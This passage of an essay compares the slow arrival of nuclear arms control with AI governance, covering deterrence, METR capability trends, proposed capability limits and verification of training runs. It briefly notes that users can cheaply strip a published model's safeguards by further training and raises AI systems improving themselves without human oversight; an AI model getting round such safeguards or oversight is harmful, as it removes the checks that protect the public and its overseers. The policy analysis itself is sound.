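The 81 years without nuclear war since Hiroshima are strong evidence against a constant yearly chance of 5%. They are much weaker evidence for 0.1% over 1%, since the lower figure makes such a record only about twice as likely. The chance also varied over time. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. If Kennedy was right, those two weeks carried more risk than thirty years at 1%.

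Survival may be even weaker evidence than this arithmetic suggests, because people can only look back from a world that survived. Imagine a thousand worlds, each with a 5% yearly chance of a war that kills everyone. After 81 years about 16 would remain, and historians in all 16 would find no such war in their records, just as they would in a world that had never been in danger.

Some philosophers reply that survivors should still favour the safer explanation, because safe worlds are far more likely to last long enough to have historians. The effect also depends on how deadly the war would be. A bomb exploding at Goldsboro, or a nuclear torpedo sinking an American ship, would have left plenty of people to write about it. The absence of such smaller disasters is therefore ordinary evidence that the weapons and the people guarding them were more reliable than the most alarming accounts imply.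 It is weaker evidence about the risk of a war large enough to destroy the societies that keep records.

### Peace without treaties

The opposing case is that nuclear weapons themselves prevented war. A leader who expects nuclear retaliation has a strong reason not to attack, and a reason to avoid small conflicts that might grow. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) describes the view that nuclear weapons discourage escalation at every level, and quotes the political scientist John Mearsheimer calling them "the ultimate deterrent". The two superpowers were hostile for more than forty years without fighting each other directly. *How Dangerous?* (Gavin, 2020) adds that no one has used a nuclear weapon since 1945 despite many crises, and that the last real threat of thermonuclear war was arguably the Cuban missile crisis.

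If deterrence kept the peace, an early agreement might have made things worse. The Second World War killed more than 60 million people, and nuclear weapons caused only a tiny share of those deaths. Abolishing the bomb in 1946 would have left the large Soviet army facing a weak Western Europe. A low limit on warheads could also have tempted each side to strike first, since a small arsenal is easier to destroy.

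Deterrence does not protect against every danger, though. It depends on leaders making deliberate choices, so it could not have stopped a faulty switch from setting off a bomb over North Carolina. It can also increase the risk of accidents, because forces that can retaliate at short notice are easier to launch by mistake. Deterrence also doesn't rule out fighting between nuclear powers. Perry World House notes that India bombed targets deep inside Pakistan during a conflict of several days in May 2025. Neither country used a nuclear weapon, which suggests that deterrence may prevent nuclear attacks even when it fails to prevent conventional ones.

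Governments also restrained themselves without waiting for a treaty on weapons.

| Measure | Date | Years from July 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian custody of American bombs | January 1947 | 1.5 |
| A norm against using nuclear weapons | Evident by 1953 | Under 8 |
| Order to fit electronic locks | June 1962 | 16.9 |
| Agreement on the Moscow–Washington hotline | June 1963 | 17.9 |

Under the Atomic Energy Act, civilians had custody of the bombs, so the armed forces could not use one without a decision from the president. Truman refused a military request for custody in 1948. This early restraint did not last. Truman transferred a few bombs during the Korean War, and by the end of the 1950s the armed forces held most of the stockpile, much of it on bases abroad.

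Electronic locks called permissive action links partly replaced civilian custody. They block a weapon's arming circuit until someone enters a code, so a soldier or thief who has the weapon but not the code cannot set it off. Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in June 1962. Other parts of the arsenal got them later, and submarine missiles went without them for decades.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline because messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken many hours to arrive during the Cuban crisis. It was a written link, not a telephone, and it began working in August 1963. The two governments had agreed to it six weeks before they signed the Partial Test Ban. The locks came fourteen months before that treaty, so neither measure was in place during the first sixteen years of the nuclear age.

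The norm against using nuclear weapons had a much longer effect. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that leaders came to see using them as wrong as well as risky. In March 1953 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, complained about the taboo to the National Security Council and wanted to break it down, which suggests it already constrained him. Fear of retaliation cannot easily explain why the United States did not use the bomb in Vietnam, against an enemy that had none. Critics reply that American leaders also worried about the Soviet and Chinese response, and that a bomb was of little use against scattered forces in the jungle. Even if Tannenwald is right, a norm that restrained leaders who were thinking calmly would have been less likely to restrain a submarine captain who believed he was under attack.

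### What earlier agreement could have changed

If rules for encounters between armed forces had been adopted earlier, they would probably have lowered the chance of war, because they dealt with the kind of confusion that occurred during the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement were most needed during that crisis, but both came after it. They required little, and neither side had to give up a weapon or admit an inspector.

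Limits on weapons would have reduced the size of a war more than its likelihood. If the 1952 proposal to ban thermonuclear tests had succeeded, a war over Cuba might have involved fission bombs of up to half a megaton instead of weapons many times larger. It would still have killed millions, but more cities would have survived. Smaller arsenals would also have meant fewer bombs in the air and fewer chances for an accident like the one at Goldsboro.

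If the yearly chance of nuclear war was 1% and better rules would have halved it, introducing them ten years earlier would have cut the chance of war during that decade from 9.6% to 4.9%. Nobody knows the true figures, and if deterrence was already keeping the chance very low, the benefit would have been much smaller. But the possible loss was so large that even a reduction of one percentage point would have been very valuable.

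Premise 4 is therefore well supported for the deaths from testing and plausible but unproven for nuclear war. It is weakest for technical failures. A better switch would have removed the immediate cause at Goldsboro, as a more reliable satellite would have near Moscow, and each government could have made its fix on its own.

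## What the nuclear case suggests for fast AI

Premise 5 extends the argument from nuclear weapons to AI. It holds if dangerous AI capabilities grow quickly, if limiting them requires rivals' consent, and if the danger grows while everyone waits. Scholars have often drawn on nuclear history for AI policy, but mostly for purposes that depend less on the two cases being alike.

### What scholars have taken from nuclear history

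Hatz found the 43 works in the review by searching academic databases and the web for English-language texts that combined nuclear terms such as "arms control" with "artificial intelligence". Hatz included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, but excluded those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in any depth. The total therefore shows that many people use the comparison, but it does not measure how many experts accept it.

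| Problem area | Nuclear history used | What the works take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Early development | From the discovery of fission to the failed plans of 1946 | Openings for ambitious plans are brief, and secrecy both leaks and damages trust |
| International security | Deterrence and the arms race | Rivals may be able to discourage each other from seeking dominance |
| Institutions and agreements | The IAEA and arms control treaties | Limits should be narrow and checkable, and hardware may be easier to control than software |
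| Domestic safety | Regulation of nuclear power | Developers should show in advance that risks stay below a set level |

Hatz's main finding is that most of these uses do not require AI to closely resemble the bomb. Deterrence theory gives writers terms for describing rivalry, including how rivalry over AI differs. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning about proposals that lock in one country's lead. Because statesmen once discussed handing every dangerous nuclear plant to an international body, people can raise similarly radical ideas about AI without sounding naive.

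Premise 5 predicts that rules for AI will lag as rules for nuclear weapons did, so it depends on the same causes of delay operating in both cases. Critics of the analogy cite the speed of AI progress as one difference. That may be a good reason not to copy nuclear institutions, but it makes lag more of a worry.

### Two races and a short lead

In 2022 Ord hoped that AI would avoid the arms-race pressures of the 1940s, since the world was not on the brink of total war and the new technologies were not weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution working paper by the historian Ferguson (2026), describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China. Ferguson saw little sign of an agreement between the two countries. The American government's stated strategy is "global AI dominance", and in March 2026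 the White House asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI.

Either government could regulate its own companies without the other's consent, as Congress did with the Atomic Energy Act. But the strictest limits depend on rivals accepting them too, because a country would find it hard to keep a rule that made it lose the lead to a rival not bound by it.

Delay is also likely to increase the danger, because capabilities spread. In 2026 Anthropic developed Mythos, a model that found a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system used for firewalls. Ferguson reports Anthropic's estimate that open-source models, foreign programmes and actors outside anyone's control would match Mythos within six to 18 months. By comparison, the American monopoly on the fission bomb lasted four years, and by Ord's dates the fifth country to build one did so 19 years after the United States.

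### Doublings in eighteen years and in nine months

Counting the doublings during a lag requires a measure of AI capability that grows at a fairly steady rate. A convenient one is the time horizon, which the research organisation METR publishes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR times human experts on software tasks and has an AI model attempt the same tasks. Researchers then fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a human would need. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which that chance is 50%. A five-hour horizon therefore indicates how difficult a task the model can manage, and the model itself usually works several times faster than a person.

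In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks. The most capable model in that update, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of 320 minutes. The eighteen years in the table are the agreement lag for the fission bomb. The 281 days run from 28 October 1962, when the Cuban missile crisis ended, to the signing of the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963.

| METR's trend | Doubling time | Doublings in 18 years | Doublings in 281 days | Growth in 281 days |
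|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 33 | 1.4 | 2.7 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 50 | 2.1 | 4.4 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 74 | 3.2 | 9 times |

The eighteen-year column is meaningless as a forecast, because fifty doublings from 320 minutes would give a time horizon of nearly 700 billion years. Extrapolating the early growth of the American nuclear stockpile fails in the same way. The stockpile doubled every eight months from 1947 to 1950. At that rate it would have reached about 1.7 billion warheads by 1965, but it peaked at 31,255 in 1967. An eighteen-year lag for AI would outlast the current trend, and probably most of today's assumptions about what AI is and who controls it.

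The nine-month column is a much safer extrapolation because it extends a trend of about three years by less than one. Governments have also moved that fast before, though it is close to the best they managed on nuclear weapons. Both leaders had just had a bad fright, and the final talks took only ten days. The weapons hardly changed in the meantime, since the American stockpile grew by only about 10% between 1962 and 1963.

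Ministers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty about nine months after the Cuban missile crisis ended. If an AI treaty took that long, the time horizon of the best models, meaning the length of the tasks they can handle, would grow more than fourfold on the trend since 2023, or between threefold and sixfold allowing for the uncertainty in METR's estimate. If the best model could handle five-hour tasks at the start, its successors could handle tasks of about three working days by the signing. A treaty that described the first model accurately might not cover the later ones.

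A longer time horizon does not translate directly into more danger. METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than most real work. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. DuBridge could convert a bomb's energy into area destroyed, but there is no accepted rule for converting a time horizon into harm.

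It is also hard to base a treaty on this measure. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Mythos, it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A limit stated in hours would have needed a new test within months of METR's January update. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. An agreement on AI would need something like Bohr's standing committee of experts from the start.

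### Whether progress is speeding up

The doubling formula assumes a constant rate, but METR's doubling times get shorter as the starting year gets later. Newer evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI released the losses of its own models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026).

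*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed these figures for METR. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's code, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in nine months as it would in more than five years at the old one. By AI Impacts' method, that is a discontinuity of about four and a half years. The acceleration is marked, but far smaller than the jump in explosive power in 1945, which was a discontinuity of almost 7,000 years.

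The sevenfold figure probably overstates the change in what models can do. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted on 5 December that two capability indices show no such break in trend. It suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which a loss figure would not reflect. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, gives a simpler explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem in early 2026 and gained two years of research progress at once. If so, the steep part of the curve reflects one company catching up and may not last.

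METR's study of Anthropic gives a milder estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the study as finding that capabilities at the company have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI systems doing AI research. Even a twofold acceleration would matter a great deal to negotiators. If growth in the time horizon sped up by that much, its doubling time would drop from 131 days to about 65, and the horizon would grow twentyfold in the nine months after a crisis.

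### Plans that exist before the opening

Kennedy and Khrushchev could use the months after the Cuban crisis because their diplomats already had a draft. Zaidi and Dafoe argue, as Allen and Chan did in an earlier study, that such openings are brief. People who start planning only when one appears are likely to finish too late.

Planners can start with rough knowledge. Ord compares the British MAUD report of July 1941 with what happened four years later. The report estimated that a plant able to make ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American uranium plants cost over forty times as much. Its forecast of the bomb's power was much closer, at 3.6 kilotons, about a quarter of the Hiroshima yield. An official drafting rules in 1941 would have cared more about the bomb's power than its cost, and the report gave a usable estimate of that power.

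Some works in Hatz's review do this kind of preparation for AI. Baker argued in 2023 that governments could make verifying an AI treaty about as manageable as verifying a nuclear one, provided they focus on physical things such as chips and develop the methods beforehand. Hickey drew on the INF Treaty to recommend making permitted and prohibited AI systems easier to tell apart, as the X-ray sensor did for Soviet missiles.

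Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) returned to the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control. They also proposed a version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that would limit how many countries have advanced AI, set norms for its use and share its benefits. Neither scheme looks likely at present, but the outline of the Partial Test Ban also looked unlikely for four years, until Khrushchev accepted it.

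### Limits before the capability exists

The 1952 panel wanted to ban thermonuclear tests before the first one, and AI companies are now discussing limits on the same principle. On 4 December 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) responded to a proposal from Pachocki. Companies would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its AI had reached a particular milestone. Above all, Kaplan wants to avoid recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) without human oversight.

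The proposal improves on a fixed pause because the wait would last as long as the safety work took. But it would be harder to police than the 1952 ban. Debris would have exposed a thermonuclear test, whereas a company calculates a model's loss in private, as OpenAI did using a sample of its own code.

Loss also measures only part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write software. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make its models more capable, unless the other measurements detected the change. Kaplan thinks that basing a limit on loss has several drawbacks, and that a complete scheme would have to compensate for them.

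Pachocki hesitated before publishing OpenAI's figures because competitors could use them to see where the company stands. This is a mild form of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security, in which information that would reassure a rival could also help it. Pachocki decided that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the competitive risk, and Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's curve. Both were more open than the American and Soviet governments were in the 1940s, though a loss curve is far less sensitive than the location of a bomb plant.

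Companies could also make such promises without waiting for a treaty, as the nuclear powers did when they stopped testing from 1958 to 1961, though promises of this kind can end quickly.

### Why safety work cannot wait for the last stretch

One approach to AI safety is to make systems more powerful first and work out how to control them just before they reach general intelligence. Ord thinks the Manhattan Project shows why this would fail. Despite the secrecy at Los Alamos, important ideas leaked roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. In 1944 the head of the Soviet programme noted that his latest batch of stolen documents ran to about 3,000 pages. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years.

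Attempts to tighten security could give secrets away. The first release of the Smyth Report mentioned a problem called reactor poisoning, and American officials removed the sentence about it from the second release. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned that the problem was important.

Ord concludes that even an AI developer with wartime security would have rivals close behind and almost no lead to use for safety work, so research on control has to proceed alongside research on capability. Ord concedes that the success of Soviet spying may have depended on unusual conditions, including many sympathisers who spied out of conviction. But commercial laboratories in peacetime would have trouble matching even the wartime security that those spies got past.

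Faster research might make a short lead more useful. If AI systems did most of the work, two months could be enough for safety research that would take people years. But this would help only if the developers could already trust those systems to do the research, and much of that research is meant to establish whether they can. Hatz also describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can backfire by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. So early safety work does not remove the need for an agreement about pace.

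Secrecy also makes safety checks less reliable. In the summer of 1942 Teller noticed that the heat of a nuclear explosion might set off fusion in the air or the oceans and burn the whole planet. The scientists redid the calculations and concluded that it could not happen. They were right, but no outsider reviewed their work, and they badly wanted their country to have the bomb. Ord compares this with the Bravo test of 1954, whose designers had more knowledge and time but still got the yield wrong by a factor of three.

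### What a crisis leaves behind

An agreement that follows a crisis tends to address the problem the crisis exposed. The Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline, and alarm over fallout led to a treaty that did not restrict the warheads themselves.

The same thing could easily happen with AI. A serious AI cyberattack might lead to rules on cyberattacks but none on systems that their developers cannot control. The response to Mythos already follows this pattern. The model was alarming mainly because it could break into software, and Anthropic gave more than 50 large organisations access to it. A critic whom Ferguson quotes wants a scheme that covers the whole industry, has legal force and deals with a wider range of threats.

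Governments that wait for a crisis before making rules are therefore likely to get rules that cover only one kind of catastrophe. Planning beforehand could make those rules broader. In 1963 the two sides had no draft of a complete test ban that both found tolerable, so they signed a narrower one. If they had had such a draft, negotiators could have used the alarm over one danger to limit others.

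### Détente, deterrence and sharing the benefits

Ferguson compares the present with the years from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. China has no equivalent of the best American models, and Xi Jinping might reasonably fear an attack before it catches up. Ferguson worries that China could act first, for instance by taking control of trade with Taiwan, which makes nearly all the most advanced chips. He proposes a détente based on AI arms control. The companies would bind themselves to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. The American and Chinese governments would use their joint dominance of advanced AI to keep models like Mythos from spreading, much as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons in the late 1960s.

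Ferguson thinks China should negotiate now because it is behind. Nuclear history only partly supports this. Ferguson acknowledges that the Soviet government would not discuss limits on its arsenal until it had caught up. But it signed the Partial Test Ban while still behind, so a weaker country may accept a modest agreement that doesn't require it to admit inspectors or make its inferiority permanent. A country that did not yet have a model like Mythos would be much less likely to accept a ban on spreading such models.

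The stronger side may not want to give up its advantage. Ferguson quotes a May 2026 statement in which Anthropic urged American policymakers "to lock in a 12-24 month lead". But in Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that no rival will regard such an arrangement as fair. Ferguson also doubts that meeting Trump in Beijing that month did much to reassure Xi.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence instead. Their 2025 proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, adapts the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Each power would be able to attack the other's critical AI infrastructure, and this shared vulnerability could deter both from seeking dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. Because the proposal would not require a treaty, it could in principle avoid the agreement lag.

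Nuclear deterrence became more stable when both sides had weapons that could survive an attack, but the scheme proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues depends on AI infrastructure staying easy to damage. A government that expected sabotage would have strong reasons to hide its computing centres and to refuse inspectors who could tell a rival where to strike. The threat of sabotage also works only if each side can see in time that the other is close to success, and in 1949 the Soviet bomb surprised most American intelligence officers. Baum and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, would instead protect AI infrastructure by threatening to retaliate against anyone who attacks it.

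O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) is modeled on Eisenhower's 1953 speech at the United Nations. Participating countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to countries that stayed out. This resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it gives countries without advanced AI a reason to join. Eisenhower's proposal took more than three and a half years to become a working agency. At METR's rate since 2023, the time horizon would double about ten times in that period, growing about a thousandfold.

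## Where the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI fails

AI differs from nuclear weapons in many ways, but only some of the differences affect how long governance is likely to take. A difference can lengthen or shorten the lag. It can also invalidate the comparison by removing one of the three conditions in premise 5: fast growth, a need for rivals' consent, and danger that grows with delay.

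In their study of the Baruch Plan's lessons for AI, Zaidi and Dafoe list eleven differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Seven concern the technology. Private companies lead AI development, the research is more public, and AI has already spread through the economy. AI's dangers are harder to see, its accidents are harder to prevent, compliance is harder to check, and its strategic value may never level off. The other four concern the historical period. In 1945 a catastrophic war had just ended, and everyone could see what the bomb had done to two cities. The United States and the Soviet Union also had incompatible economic systems and knew less about each other than the great powers do now. Zaidi and Dafoe still think the case is worth studying, and Hatz agrees that an analogy can inform policy even when the technologies differ substantially.

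### Companies in place of governments

The American government owned the wartime bomb project, and firms such as Chrysler and DuPont worked on it as contractors. With AI, the state has become a "mere tenant", according to a December 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) puts the Manhattan Project at less than $50 billion and current investment in AI data centres at more than $400 billion.

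A government can regulate its own companies without a rival's agreement, which should shorten the lag for domestic rules. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) consider this domestic work harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, it did not have to consider an atomic industry with customers and shareholders. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) reports a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. A government whose economy depends on AI investment has a strong reason to delay any rule that would slow that investment. Another difference is policymakers' technical knowledge. In 1946 Oppenheimer taught the State Department's consultants the physics they needed. At the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable in February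 2026, participants said that policymakers often do not understand current models well enough to write precise rules.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks writers on the analogy have neglected command and control, safety, and the effect of calling AI a new Manhattan Project. She points out that an American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and that the head of an AI company can likewise decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. She finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. But a missile kills within half an hour, while a released model does its damage later, when people misuse it.

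Governments have time to act on an AI model, which they lack with missiles. A legislature could require a company to submit its models for testing before release, and could restrict a model afterwards if problems appeared. But it would have to act on each model quickly, before copies spread.

Private ownership of AI labs may also matter less to a rival than it does at home. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the more seriously Americans take AI's military dangers, the more reason China has to treat American companies as part of a national security project. Limits on AI would then need the consent of rival states, much as limits on nuclear weapons did in 1946. On balance, private development seems likely to lengthen the governance lag, because it adds powerful opponents of regulation without removing the need for an international agreement.

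### A technology with many peaceful uses

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) objects to proposals for an AI version of the IAEA. It argues that AI has much wider uses than nuclear technology, that it has no scarce ingredient suppliers can withhold, and that its strategic value rises gradually with performance.

The comparison fails first because AI is useful in almost every industry, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Klyman and Piliero add that a power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, so inspectors have specific activities to look for. There is no such line between peaceful and dangerous AI, because a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

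The line between civilian and military nuclear technology was not always clear, since the 1946 idea of making reactor fuel useless for bombs proved impractical. But missile silos are easy to recognise. Daley draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to contrast silos with fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large computing cluster falls between the two, because it is as easy to spot as a factory but the same chips may serve customers, scientists and spies.

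AI's wide civilian use should lengthen the lag for any broad limit, because more people would lose from such a limit. But it may shorten the lag for particular uses that existing regulators already cover. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on organisations such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for technologies that many people use. An agency that already approves medical devices can examine one that contains AI without waiting for a treaty.

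The objection that nuclear institutions are the wrong model for AI is a good reply to people who want to copy them. It is a weaker objection to premise 5, which requires only that the causes of delay be the same. A drug regulator has no authority over the models that a foreign competitor trains, and aviation standards work partly because countries want their aircraft to use each other's airports. Rivals who expect to gain from racing don't have a similar interest in common rules. If nuclear institutions are the wrong model, governments may also need longer to work out a suitable one.

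### Scarce uranium and software that copies

Horowitz and Kahn describe the non-proliferation system as an export cartel for nuclear materials. A cartel works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Enriched uranium and plutonium meet that condition fairly well, but a trained AI model meets it less well because it is software.

Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture and depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that this concentration will last. Smugglers have already taken large numbers of restricted chips into China, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up, and better algorithms can get more out of existing chips.

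American officials in 1945 also overestimated their control of uranium, so today's concentrated chip production does not seem a much weaker basis for control than uranium was. Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China together have more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI, so an agreement between those two governments would cover most of it.

The sharper difference is how easily a model can spread once somebody has built it. Moving a nuclear weapon, or the equipment to make one, takes a large operation that intelligence agencies may notice. But after a company publishes a model, anyone can download it. Klyman and Piliero note that users can then cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further on dangerous material.

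Copying therefore makes a lag of any length more harmful. The American nuclear stockpile grew for two decades before the first limits, but governments could still dismantle the weapons later, whereas nobody can recall every copy of a model. A late rule on chips could still restrict the next generation of models, but it could do little about the current one. This makes premise 4, that delay raises the chance of catastrophe, stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons.

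### Many releases and no Hiroshima

Most people learned about the bomb after it had destroyed a city. By contrast, ChatGPT had a million users within days of its release in 2022, according to Klyman and Piliero, and many more capable models have followed. Gibbons quotes two writers in *Foreign Affairs* who find nothing comparable to this kind of public release in nuclear history.

Frequent releases let governments try out rules on a series of weaker AI models, which they could not do with nuclear weapons in 1945. They can watch how people misuse one model before the next arrives. This should shorten the proposal lag, and official plans have come early. The Council of Europe produced a convention on AI in 2024, although the convention did not settle the competition between the United States and China.

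AI has advanced through a series of releases, which makes it hard to say when the dangerous capability arrived. The governance lag is more than three years longer if measured from ChatGPT than if measured from Mythos, which Anthropic disclosed in April 2026. Gradual progress also gives negotiators no obvious point at which to set a limit. The 1952 panel could propose stopping before the first thermonuclear test because everyone would have known when the test happened.

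A company does not have to release its best model. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations at first, and a company that kept a much stronger system to itself could still surprise governments. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn of what is essentially governance lag, because leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations.

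AI has also not produced a shared shock like Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe list this as a difference between AI and nuclear weapons, and add that the risks of AI accidents can seem subtle or far-fetched. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today’s AI Threat* suggests that AI resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear war, because its harm may spread through connected systems in uncertain ways. Harm of that kind would not give politicians a single, sudden event to respond to.

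AI has had no shock comparable to Hiroshima, which probably lengthens the lag before governments reach an agreement. But Hiroshima's effect is easy to exaggerate, since it led to plans and no treaty. The Partial Test Ban followed the Cuban missile crisis, which ended without a nuclear explosion, so a frightening near miss with AI might be enough to make governments act. They may take longer if the harm builds up gradually, as fallout did. More than nine years passed between the Bravo test and the Partial Test Ban.

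### Value that may never level off

The strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country has a second-strike capability, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which the value of AI would do the same. A better model might find more weaknesses in an opponent's software or speed up research on other weapons, so each side could always hope to negotiate from a stronger position later.

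Horowitz and Kahn think nuclear weapons are unusual because a country either has them or does not, and even a crude bomb transforms its position. AI, by contrast, becomes more useful as it improves. This contrast is slightly overstated, since the Soviet Union had the bomb in 1949 but refused to discuss limits on its arsenal until it had roughly caught up with the United States. Rivals need to feel safe enough before they stop, and with nuclear weapons that point came long after the first test.

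If AI development reaches no stalemate like the one that led to the nuclear treaties of 1968 and 1972, those treaties are poor precedents, and the governance lag for AI could be much longer than it was for nuclear weapons.

Horowitz and Kahn allow for one exception to their argument. A breakthrough to superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI's value binary. They regard superintelligence as an ambiguous and unproven idea, but many supporters of AI treaties worry about this case. It would be worse for diplomacy than the nuclear case, because a leader who expected a permanent advantage would have little reason to bargain it away. The comparison with the 1960s would then no longer hold, but the comparison with the failed negotiations of 1946 still would.

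### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Coe and Vaynman explain why inspections can endanger the country that admits them. Daley argues that AI makes this problem self-reinforcing, so that progress on one part of verification can make another part worse.

His reference case is an agreement between the United States and China about training runs, the long computations that produce new models. Each country could still legally conduct runs on covered chips above a set amount of computation, but it would have to declare them in advance and allow monitoring. This would give each country warning of the other's large runs, and it would be easier to accept than a limit on capability.

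National laws would require laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large computing clusters to keep records that they could not secretly alter. A joint technical secretariat would compare those records with lists of chips and ask for access to a site if they did not match. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

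To check that a run stayed below the threshold, the secretariat might want to know how many chips a site had, how they were connected, how busy they were and what they were computing. The answers would also reveal how fast a country could gather computing power in an emergency, which sites worked on national security, and how a leading company trained its models.

Better analysis makes the secrets harder to protect. An AI system could combine even a harmless-looking list of start and finish times with satellite images, power use and job advertisements to work out a laboratory's schedule. Each side would also have to assume that its rival would keep the data and study it later with stronger tools.

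A government that feared spying would hand over less. Its rival would be less certain that it was complying, and opponents of the agreement could use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks. Those would need more access, which would increase the fear of spying. How much doubt to accept would be a political judgement, as it was in the 1963 dispute over inspections, but Daley expects the technical basis for that judgement to keep changing during the negotiations.

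A fixed limit on training computation would become less effective as algorithms improved. If the computation needed for a given result halved every year, after three years a run just below the limit could achieve what had once required eight times the limit. A company could also split a run among several sites or countries. Models can gain abilities after training by using more computation on each answer, which a limit on training runs would not cover.

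Daley calls his main remedy filterability. Monitoring equipment should separate the fact an inspector needs from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to confirm what the equipment recorded, kept and passed on. The X-ray sensor at the Soviet missile factory did something similar. Researchers have reduced information leaks in six narrowly defined AI verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

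He also wants the two countries to test equipment together before they negotiate. Scientists working on the comprehensive nuclear test ban did this for two decades, which is far too slow for AI. Detection also has to be fast during a training run, because discovering a forbidden run after someone has copied the finished model gives no warning.

The loop is plausible, but Daley does not show that it must end in failure. The outcome depends on whether each improvement in monitoring reveals more about compliance than about secrets. Filterable equipment could reverse the loop, with safer inspections leading to more access and less suspicion. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, acknowledges that verification conflicts with security and that it is difficult to prove something did not happen, but concludes that verification may be workable. Baker's *Nuclear Arms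 Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for agreements focused on chips.

Checking hardware is not enough to verify every rule about AI. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that treaty inspectors have traditionally relied on physical measurements, which cannot confirm how a model will behave. The difficulty of verification therefore seems likely to lengthen the governance lag more for rules about what models may do than for rules about large training runs.

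Daley accepts that his proposal depends on shared interests. It would appeal to both sides only if neither expected a small lead to last. He calls the analogy with arms control "methodological, not strategic", meaning that AI negotiators can learn from old treaties how to think about inspections but cannot infer from them that rivals will want a treaty.

### The case against trying

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think that even attempting AI arms control would be harmful. They call it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. The same model can draft a legal document or a fraudulent email, with no visible change for an inspector to find.

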